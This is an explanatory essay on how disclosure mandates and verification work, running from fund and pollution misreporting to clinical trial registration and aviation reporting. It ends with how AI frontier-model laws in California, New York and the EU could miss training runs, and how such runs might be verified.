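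These results are surprising because investors still couldn't see the trades. They also call for some caution, because researchers can't see the trades either and usually infer misreporting from suspicious patterns, such as too many small gains and too few small losses. A fund that learned to hide its misreporting better would therefore look more honest. The funds that left in 2006 also chose to leave, which would have appealed most to those that wanted to exaggerate, so the periods when the law forced funds to register are better evidence.

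Registration usually brought inspections and compliance rules as well as disclosure, and any of these might have made funds more honest. The 2011 rules help separate these effects because some funds had to disclose but were exempt from the other requirements. Misreporting fell significantly at those funds too, so inspections can't be the whole explanation.

Misreporting may have fallen partly because the funds had to tell the public whether they had an auditor and who it was. Many then hired an auditor or switched to a new one, and misreporting fell more at these funds, on average, than at the others. Several funds told Honigsberg that the disclosure rules had prompted the changes.

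Investors can't check a fund's trades, but they can call the named auditor and ask whether the fund is a client. The rule seems to have worked by making funds disclose whether anyone independent was examining their accounts, which pushed some of them to hire better auditors. Many funds changed auditors and reported more accurately just after the rules changed. They might have done both because they were already becoming more careful, but that wouldn't explain why so many did so at that point.

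### Who has to read the report

All of this seems to contradict the best-known attack on disclosure mandates, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), in which the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandates rarely achieve their aims. They mostly discuss ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions, such as borrowers choosing a loan and patients agreeing to surgery. For a mandate to work, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to explain them, and people have to read, understand and use them. Most people don't read the disclosures. Those who try soon face more forms than anyone could keep up with, and each new mandate adds another.

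US law has long required lenders to disclose interest rates and fees, but this has not measurably reduced what borrowers pay, according to research cited in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains* (Maciá, 2023).

*Finding a Better Disinfectant* (Plume, 2021) extends the criticism to rules meant to change how companies behave. The pay of American chief executives, for example, has grown faster since the SEC introduced detailed rules on disclosing it in the early 1990s. Other things also changed in those years, but an executive who can see what rivals earn has a good argument for a raise. The same kind of comparison may have led factory managers to cut emissions, and its effect depends on what the person making it wants.

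Plume proposes instead that regulators supervise large companies as they do banks, with confidential reports to the regulator. Federal bank examiners have long been able to arrive unannounced and read any document they want. The proposal would therefore change more than who reads the reports, because the regulator would no longer have to rely on what the company chose to put in them.

Fung and colleagues agree that many disclosure policies fail, but they are more hopeful about well-designed ones. They expect disclosure to work when people get the information as they make a decision, can use it easily, and respond in ways the company can see.

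Ben-Shahar and Schneider disagree with Fung and colleagues about how much simpler disclosure helps consumers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler forms would help much, because the decision itself stays complicated. Fung and colleagues can cite the hygiene grades in Los Angeles as evidence that simple disclosure works. The calorie counts on English menus favor Ben-Shahar and Schneider, since even a simple number shown at the right moment doesn't seem to have changed what people eat.

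But in the studies of mines, wells and factories, the readers who mattered seem to have been fund managers, local journalists, activists and competitors rather than ordinary consumers. They had both a reason to look and some idea of what the information meant. The fact that borrowers ignore loan documents is therefore weak evidence about whether a mutual fund will notice a safety order, and the success of the mine safety rule doesn't show that another form would help someone choosing a mortgage.

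### Reports about effort

Expert readers are much less useful when companies report on their own efforts, as many supply chain laws require. A California law makes companies disclose what they do to combat forced labor, and a German law makes them report how they look for social and environmental harm among their suppliers. Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024), in *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, point out that consumers would struggle to tell whether a company had really tried to investigate. A company could send its suppliers a questionnaire, ignore the answers and still describe this as an investigation.

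The Dodd-Frank Act requires disclosure about tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which have helped finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Listed companies whose products contain these minerals must find out where the minerals came from. If the source is in the region, the companies must also describe what they did to learn whether their purchases funded the conflict.

Maciá studied these reports from 2014 to 2016. Companies that reported a higher risk of funding the conflict had higher revenues and stock returns than companies reporting a lower risk, and more companies came to report a higher risk over time. The rule was intended to make customers and investors avoid the higher-risk companies. Maciá suggests that readers may have taken an admission of risk as a sign that a company was honest, or that it put profits first. It's also possible that hardly anyone read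 the reports and that the companies differed in some other way.

The results were more encouraging for a smaller group of companies that a nonprofit had scored on their investigations and commitments. Companies with good scores had higher revenues in later quarters. A score is much easier to use than a legal filing, but it can't make a company's account of its efforts more truthful.

Companies often don't know the facts either. Wong and colleagues cite a survey of 600 supply chain professionals in which only 6% thought their company could see its whole supply chain. In their model, a mandate can discourage such companies from finding out, even without the threat of a fine.

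Suppose half of 100 companies have a supplier that uses forced labor, but no company knows whether its supplier does. An investigation has a 50% chance of proving whether the supplier uses forced labor. If all the companies investigate and can choose what to publish, 25 will prove that their supplier is clean, 25 will hide proof of forced labor, and 50 will find nothing. Of the 75 silent companies, 50 have a supplier that uses forced labor, so customers think any silent company has a 67% chance of having such a supplier. Investigating is worthwhile because it gives a company a 25% chance of escaping that suspicion.

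If the law makes companies publish whatever they find, the only silent companies are the 50 that found nothing, and customers put their risk at 50%. A company that investigates might clear its name, but it is just as likely to have to publish proof of forced labor, so on average it does no better than one that never investigates. Since investigations cost money, companies won't investigate. The same happens if disclosure is voluntary but customers can see that a company hasn't investigated, because they then have no reason to think it is hiding anything.

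Wong and colleagues conclude that when companies don't know what their suppliers do, the best policy is to leave both their efforts to find out and their findings undisclosed unless they choose to publish the findings. This depends on customers becoming suspicious when a company publishes nothing, but people in laboratory experiments often don't react to silence that way.

The model's result is the opposite when a company already knows what its suppliers do but can't prove it. The law should then make the company disclose both its effort and its findings. A company whose supplier doesn't use forced labor can search hard in public with little risk, while one that knows its supplier does might find proof it would have to publish. Customers can therefore learn something from how hard each company searches. But the model assumes that a mandate makes reports of effort truthful. If nobody can check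 those reports, a company with something to hide can claim that it searched thoroughly and found nothing.

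## What can take the place of direct observation?

A law could require a company to hire an auditor to verify how hard it searched its supply chain. But the company would normally choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to report what the company wants to hear. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this conflict of interest matters, and whether a regulator can fix it, in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

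### Auditors the factory doesn't choose

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly audit. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send the readings to the state regulator. They can lose their license for reporting false readings. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the readings.

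The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half the plants kept the old system. For each of the others, the researchers picked an auditor at random and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

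To find out how honest the old system was, the engineers also re-checked some plants that still chose their own auditors. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers' readings put 59% above it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were at or just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard.

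Under the new system, false readings of this kind fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that hired them, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms. Some misreporting continued, since 39% of the dust readings at the assigned plants still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings there.

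Pollution also fell. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of actions against plants at over 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants less than 1.5 times over. Accurate readings therefore raised the expected penalty mainly for the worst polluters. The average drop also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11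 standard deviations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, payment from the pool, higher pay or the re-checks. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well alone. An auditor could share higher pay with the plant if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would do less if auditors still had to please plants to get hired. The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the plants under the new system but not at the others, although something else could have changed at the same time.

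Re-checking one reading in five can be enough to catch auditors who falsify readings, because auditors have many clients. If each plant has a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies readings at one plant has an 80% chance of escaping detection, but an auditor who does it at 10 plants has only about an 11% chance (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). These auditors knew about the random checks in advance, unlike the congressional campaigns that the FEC audited after the 1976 elections.

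The reform left other ways to avoid scrutiny. About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and the reform didn't significantly change that. Auditors also arranged their visits beforehand, so a plant could run its filters properly that day. Over a longer period, the engineers doing the re-checks might start colluding with the auditors. Even so, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. That makes it worth settling who chooses and pays the auditors in any similar scheme, including proposals to audit AI developers.

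### Sensors and the days they are off

Sensors can measure pollution without an auditor's visit, but someone still has to run them and pass on the readings. In China, local officials did both, although their promotion depended partly on meeting targets such as cleaner air. Local environmental bureaus sent their stations' readings to the central government, which didn't validate them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number.

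Starting in 2012, China connected its air-monitoring stations to a network that sends readings to the central government and the public in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings at 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the switch. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across) immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic meter and stayed higher. The increase was 35% of the average level recorded afterward, so the old reports apparently left out about a third of the pollution.

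The instruments that measured PM10 were the same before and after the switch, and satellites detected no sudden change in the air. Of the 74 cities for which Greenstone and colleagues could make a separate estimate, 33 showed clear signs of underreporting, which tended to be worse in poorer cities and those with dirtier air. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch. People may have been protecting themselves too little because they had believed the old figures, but the government was also publicizing the dangers of pollution at the time.

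Automation makes it harder for officials to alter readings, but they can still lower them by reducing pollution around the sensors. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* used satellite data and found that pollution fell 3.2% more near automated stations than farther away. The effect on cities as a whole was small and not statistically significant, according to a summary in the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025).

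The researchers found documents from 72 cities that ordered special measures near the stations, such as restrictions on traffic and coal. The air near the stations also became more humid, as it would if officials were spraying water to suppress dust. HKUST reports that the gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities with a history of manipulating data. Some officials who could no longer alter the readings seem to have started cleaning the air near the stations instead.

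Polluters can also take advantage of a sensor's schedule. Many American monitors for particle pollution have sampled the air only every third or sixth day, because technicians have to collect the filters by hand. The EPA used to publish the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the days between samples.

Around monitors that ran every sixth day, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. The gap was more than 7% in counties whose recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and it almost disappeared when a county's air had recently been clean. It also disappeared when a monitor shut down permanently. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so it's hard to explain this pattern unless people were responding to the schedule.

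Factories may have had help from local governments, which also want low readings because a county that fails the federal standard faces stricter rules and can lose highway money. Zou found that local governments were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. The gaps were larger in places with many wood product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and can move production from one day to another.

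The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) followed up on this work with data from 2016 to 2020. Air quality was worse on average during off days at 36% of the 423 sites with intermittent schedules, but at only 4% of the 609 sites that monitored daily. Once the inspectors accounted for the off days, 31 sites that had appeared to meet the current standard for fine particles failed it.

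The inspectors found no malicious behavior at any particular site. The EPA's air office told them that its own analyses didn't support their findings, but it didn't share those analyses. It had already agreed in December 2024 to stop publishing the schedule.

Even if the dates are kept secret, the state and local agencies that run the monitors know when each one is on and can schedule maintenance for a day when they expect bad air. They generally have to report only 75% of the scheduled readings. When the EPA audited the San Francisco Bay Area's agency in 2024, it examined about 20 data points in detail. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimates that the agency would submit about 446,000 data points on fine particles alone over the three years that such an audit covers.

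The EPA handles missing emissions data more cleverly in its Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide from power plants. Zou told Resources that if too many of a plant's readings are missing, the EPA substitutes the highest recent reading. A plant then gains nothing by switching off a monitor, and few plants have many missing readings. Unraveling depends on readers being suspicious when information is withheld, but here the regulator's rules require that suspicion.

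Live readings can help a polluter avoid detection if the polluter can see them. In 2017 Texas began giving a company data from a nearby air monitor every five minutes. According to a news organization cited by the inspector general, the company used the data to adjust its emissions whenever the monitor was picking them up. Oklahoma had given another of the company's plants similar access but withdrew it after receiving the same kind of allegation.

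### Employees who know about the fraud

Employees may know about misconduct that monitoring equipment can't detect, such as a false invoice. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each.

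The person who becomes famous for exposing a fraud isn't always the first to do so. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron. It had started the scandal before the public learned of the warnings by Sherron Watkins, the executive many people think of as the company's whistleblower.

The detection probability depends heavily on how many people know. If *n* employees know about a fraud, and each has a chance *q* of reporting it regardless of what the others do, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

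1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each person who knows about a fraud independently has a 2% chance of revealing it, a fraud known to five people has about a 10% chance of coming out, and one known to 50 has about a 64% chance. A company can lower these odds by telling fewer people. Rewards and legal protection from retaliation raise them by making employees more willing to speak.

Rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, and successful whistleblowers in this sample collected an average of $46.7 million. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in other industries.

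Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. Dyck and colleagues accounted for the differences they could measure, but they may have missed others. For example, more employees in health care might see evidence of false billing in their ordinary work. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that rewards had led to an excessive number of frivolous suits, and they recommended extending rewards to corporate fraud in general. In 2010, Congress created rewards for reporting securities violations.

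There is less evidence that legal protection helps. Among the employees who gave their names, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed because they spoke up. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave whistleblowers at listed companies new protection against retaliation, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had an effect. Their sample ends in 2004, so the protection had little time to work. The share of frauds exposed by auditors did rise over the same years, from 6% to 24%, after a new standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

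These figures cover only frauds that somebody exposed, so they can't show how often employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet. An overseer would need to know that before relying on insiders. If employees exposed a small share of the known frauds in an industry, they might rarely learn of fraud there, or they might be afraid to report it.

### Announcing a test before its result is known

Even an honest employee may not realize that the company has published one test result and hidden others. Registration addresses this by making the company announce each test before anyone knows the result. In the United States, sponsors of many clinical trials have to list them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and generally have to post the results within a year of completing them. If a sponsor withholds disappointing results, anyone can see that the trial's entry has none.

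In Ronald Dye's model of disclosure, a company with bad news can stay silent and pass for one that never ran a test. Registering a trial prevents this by putting the trial's existence on record. Registration also makes compliance with reporting rules easy to measure. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) measured it using the registry's own data in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*.

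They found that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of the trials whose results were due, according to Scimex, a science news service. Including late results raised the share to 64%, InSight+ reported. Drug companies did better than universities and hospitals, although they have more money to gain by hiding a failed drug. Trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to have results on time.

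The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked again in 2026 and found no results for 29.6% of the trials it analyzed, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2026). The agency didn't disclose which years it had covered, so this figure doesn't show whether compliance has improved. FDA (2026) announced that in March it had sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

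Sponsors have had little reason to fear a penalty. According to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the FDA can publish a notice of noncompliance and impose a fine of up to $10,000 in a single proceeding, and a sponsor can lose federal grants. A sponsor that still doesn't comply after a notice can be fined more for each further day. But the agency had never fined anyone under these rules when DeVito and colleagues published their study, which blamed the poor compliance on weak enforcement. The FDA issued its first formal notice only in 2021. A spokesperson told RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, that the 2026 messages again asked for voluntary compliance, with notices and fines as possible later steps.

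In the reporting condition R ≤ p × S, the detection probability p is the chance that a violation is both found and penalized. Registration makes a missing result almost certain to be found, but that has little effect if nobody acts on it. If the FDA fined one in every 1,000 offenders, and the fine was $10,000, hiding a result would cost $10 on average. Bad publicity may add to that, which is why DeVito and colleagues set up a public website that tracks every sponsor's compliance.

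Registration can't reveal a trial that the sponsor never registered. Many medical journals refuse to publish a trial that wasn't registered in advance, and clinical trials are hard to keep secret because patients, doctors and ethics committees know about them. A company that can run a test alone on its own premises has no such witnesses. Registration also doesn't show that the posted results are true, though a reader can compare them with what the sponsor said it would measure.

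### Reports in exchange for immunity

An overseer can also agree not to punish people in exchange for information. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake at the same place and told their airline, but the warning never reached TWA.

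The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a system for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes their names before sharing what they wrote. The FAA generally won't fine a pilot or suspend a license over a violation that the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and didn't involve a crime or an accident, and if the pilot had not committed another in the previous five years.

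In the model of self-reporting, this reduces R, what a person loses by reporting, almost to zero, so reporting is worthwhile even when the chance of being caught is small. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude and isn't sure whether a controller noticed can treat a report as free insurance. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports, which NASA uses to warn airlines and the FAA about hazards such as confusing charts and similar-sounding flight numbers. One good account can be enough for a warning, because the reader needs to understand how the mistake happened and can often confirm the hazard by looking at the chart.

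But NASA warns that the reports can't show how common any problem is. As with companies' confessions, a rise in reports may mean only that pilots are reporting more of their mistakes, perhaps because new radar software has made controllers more likely to notice them. If NASA receives 1,000 reports of altitude mistakes in a year, it can conclude only that at least 1,000 occurred, assuming each report describes a different one. Immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, so it doesn't encourage pilots to report them.

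In the early 2000s NASA tried to measure how often such events occur by telephoning more than 20,000 airline pilots, chosen at random, and asking what had happened on their recent flights. Because NASA chose whom to ask, the results didn't depend on which pilots decided to file reports, although pilots could still forget or conceal things. When a journalist asked for the results, NASA refused to release them, saying they could damage public confidence in the airlines. It published an edited version at the end of 2007, after members of Congress objected.

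## What must AI developers report, and could a training run be left out?

California, New York and the European Union now require the companies that train the most capable AI models to report on themselves. Pilots who write to NASA usually get protection from punishment, but AI developers don't, and they risk a fine if they leave out something the law requires. Developers train a model by running calculations on thousands of specialized chips, often for months, to adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it gives useful answers. Outsiders can't watch this, so an overseer usually learns about a training run only when the developer announces it.

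### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI met both thresholds, San Francisco Public Press reported.

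A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments and basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Every three months it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish only the basic facts. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the same office within 15 days.

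Anyone who uses a released model can check whether it handles the listed languages. The framework is much harder to check because it describes procedures inside the company. Developers may also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, but San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 doesn't give officials the power to read it. Outsiders who might recognize a false statement never see the confidential summaries.

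SB 53 only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

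The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold above which a developer counts as "large". Smaller frontier developers have reporting duties, but SB 53 sets no fine for ignoring them. In the reporting condition R ≤ p × S, a large developer's expected fine for a single violation is at most $1 million, even if the state is certain to catch it. A report that delayed a major product could easily cost more than that. However, a developer that stays silent also risks bad publicity and fines for several violations at once.

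New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but complained that it wasn't specific enough, and the legislature then brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version legislators first passed allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenses and let officials read most redacted passages. The final text, from the New York State Senate, removes that access and limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

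New York will be stricter than California in a few ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts for officials. Failing to file the statement can cost $1,000 a day. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will receive the reports. It opened its online portal on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and a new research center at Binghamton University will help it review the safety frameworks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws.

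DIGIT can also add reporting requirements by regulation. This may turn out to be the most useful difference, because neither state's law requires a developer to report how much computing a training run used, or even that the run took place.

### What the European Union adds

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring reports of training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also keep records of the computing, time and energy used in training, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request.

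A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. In many cases, the public sees at most summaries. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but it still has to obey the Act.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission can also demand documents and test models itself, so it can do more than compare one company document with another. But testing a finished model won't reveal how many operations its training took.

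| Report | Who receives it | What the recipient can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | The public, with redactions | Little outside the company |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | The public, with redactions | The released model, for some items |
| Summary of risks from internal use (California, New York) | A state office, in confidence | Little outside the company |
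| Notice of a model above 10²⁵ operations (EU) | European Commission | The developer's documents |

### Why legislators began with transparency

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have regulated developers more directly, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked three scholars to lead a working group on what the state should do. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argued for more transparency because AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their models can do and had not agreed on what to publish. The group compared this with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer.

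Reports can also help legislators decide what to regulate later. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a group that sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that "we don't really know what the harms are going to be". Legislators may require the wrong precautions if they write detailed safety rules too early, but they may act too late if they wait for a disaster. Reporting duties do less harm than either mistake, provided the reports are accurate enough to learn from.

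Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify" and recommended outside evaluations and whistleblower protections as well as publication. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but leaves out most of the outside verification. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million, and made developers publish their assessments of risks from internal use. Legislators cut all of this to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers.

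SB 1047 had gone further, requiring developers to hire an outside auditor and letting the attorney general request unredacted records. It also required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model, with fines starting at $50,000. For training runs, this requirement was probably the most important loss, because a company renting chips would have had to explain its plans to the operator before training began. It would have been less effective for Google or Meta, which own their clusters and would have been assessing themselves.

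Newsom objected that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. That criticism of the threshold is fair, but SB 53 has one too. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said audit rules could return under the next governor. Newsom has since signed two bills that set standards for outside AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

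### The developer does the counting

No official counts the operations in a training run. The developer does this itself, usually by multiplying four numbers:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a company has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it uses 40% of their capacity for 150 days, or about 13 million seconds. The total is about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the American threshold. At 38% of capacity, the total is about 9.8 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. SB 53 doesn't explain how to measure the share of capacity used, so even an honest company near the threshold could be unsure whether the law applies. A company that wants to avoid the law could pick the lower estimate, and officials would have no figure of their own to challenge it.

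The company could also use the same chips to train two separate models for 75 days each. Each run would take about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so neither model would count as a frontier model in California or New York, though both runs would be well above the European threshold.

A developer can't avoid the law by splitting a model's training into stages, because both states add up the computation used in the original run and in any later training the developer does. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and another 2 × 10²⁵ on teaching the model to solve problems by trial and error, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. A developer therefore has to keep a running total for as long as it keeps training a model.

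The rules are less clear when one model produces the training material for another. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations having a large model write practice problems, then another 6 × 10²⁵ training a new model on them. The American laws mention only training and modifications, so on a literal reading the new model falls below the threshold. The introduction to the EU AI Act says that the operations used to generate synthetic data count toward the total.

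Splitting one big training run into two half-sized runs usually produces weaker models. The five companies that California's law was known to cover would also find it hard to deny that they had ever trained a frontier model. The threshold is therefore easier to exploit for a newcomer, or for a large company's less powerful models. It may also become a worse guide to danger over time, because developers will need fewer operations to produce the same abilities as they learn to train models more efficiently.

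A training run can legally be missing from the public record, as One Nation's early television ads in Wisconsin were. In California and New York, a developer has to produce a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, and the report doesn't have to include the amount of computing used. If a large developer trains a model and keeps it for its own staff, the only routine report that might mention it is the confidential summary of risk assessments. That summary doesn't have to list every model, and smaller frontier developers don't have to send one.

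SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any needed changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. In doing so, the department must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

The federal government briefly required more. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department about planned and current training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Officials would have had reason to ask questions if a cluster was much larger than its owner's declared runs required, although the same company might have written both reports. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

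### Records that other people hold

To train a frontier model, a developer must buy or rent chips and use a lot of electricity, so other companies hold evidence about its activities. The chip manufacturer knows how many chips it sold, and the power company knows how much electricity a data center used. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company knows how many the developer used and for how long.

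Chip sales are most useful for ruling out a large run. A company with only 5,000 of the chips in the example could perform at most 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 150 days, even running them nonstop. An overseer who knew the company had no other chips could be confident that it hadn't crossed 10²⁶ in that time. But owning 20,000 chips doesn't prove a company trained a frontier model, because it might have used them to answer customers' questions. Companies can also resell chips or rent more abroad.

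Cloud accounts come closer to showing what happened. A customer who uses 20,000 connected chips without a break for five months is probably training something large, since chip use for serving ordinary users would rise and fall with demand during the day. But the bill wouldn't show whether the customer trained one model or two. The largest developers also own many of their data centers, so much of their work never appears on a cloud company's bill.

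Electricity use is harder for a developer to hide, but it reveals even less about the work. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts. The power company can measure that, and a local official can probably find the building, but neither can tell from the meter what the chips are calculating.

An overseer could also estimate the computing from the model. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about

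operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

where tokens are the fragments of words in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights that learned from 42 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations. But developers often keep both numbers secret, and neither state's frontier law requires them. California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013, that does require companies to disclose roughly how much data they used, though they may give a range. If the company in this example reported between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens, the estimate would run from 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁶, with the threshold in between. And that is if the overseer somehow knew the number of weights.

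Together, these records would make it hard to hide a very large training run by a company that nobody suspected of having so many chips. They would help much less in determining what a known developer did with chips it is known to have. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires officials to collect these records.

### Proving what the chips did

Researchers are working on ways for a developer to prove what it trained without handing over the model. In one approach, the developer publishes cryptographic fingerprints of its training data and of the weights it saves during training. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector can later pick two consecutive saved versions of the model, repeat the training between them, and check whether the result matches the later version.

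The inspector can repeat a random sample of the run's stages instead of the whole run. If a developer falsified 50 of 1,000 stages, an inspector who repeated 20 at random would have about a 64% chance of including at least one falsified stage (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Repeating 20 stages would take about 2% as much computing as the original run, which could still cost millions of dollars for the largest models.

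Inspectors can use fingerprints to test a training run that the developer has declared, but an undeclared run has no fingerprints to check. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory. An inspector could examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run each snapshot came from. Inspectors would also need to track who bought the chips, because a developer could otherwise train on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

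Shavit's plan would create a record that the developer couldn't easily edit, somewhat like China's air-monitoring stations after they began sending readings directly to the central government. The plan would require cooperation from chip makers, access to data centers for inspectors, and chips that resist tampering by owners with plenty of time and engineering skill.

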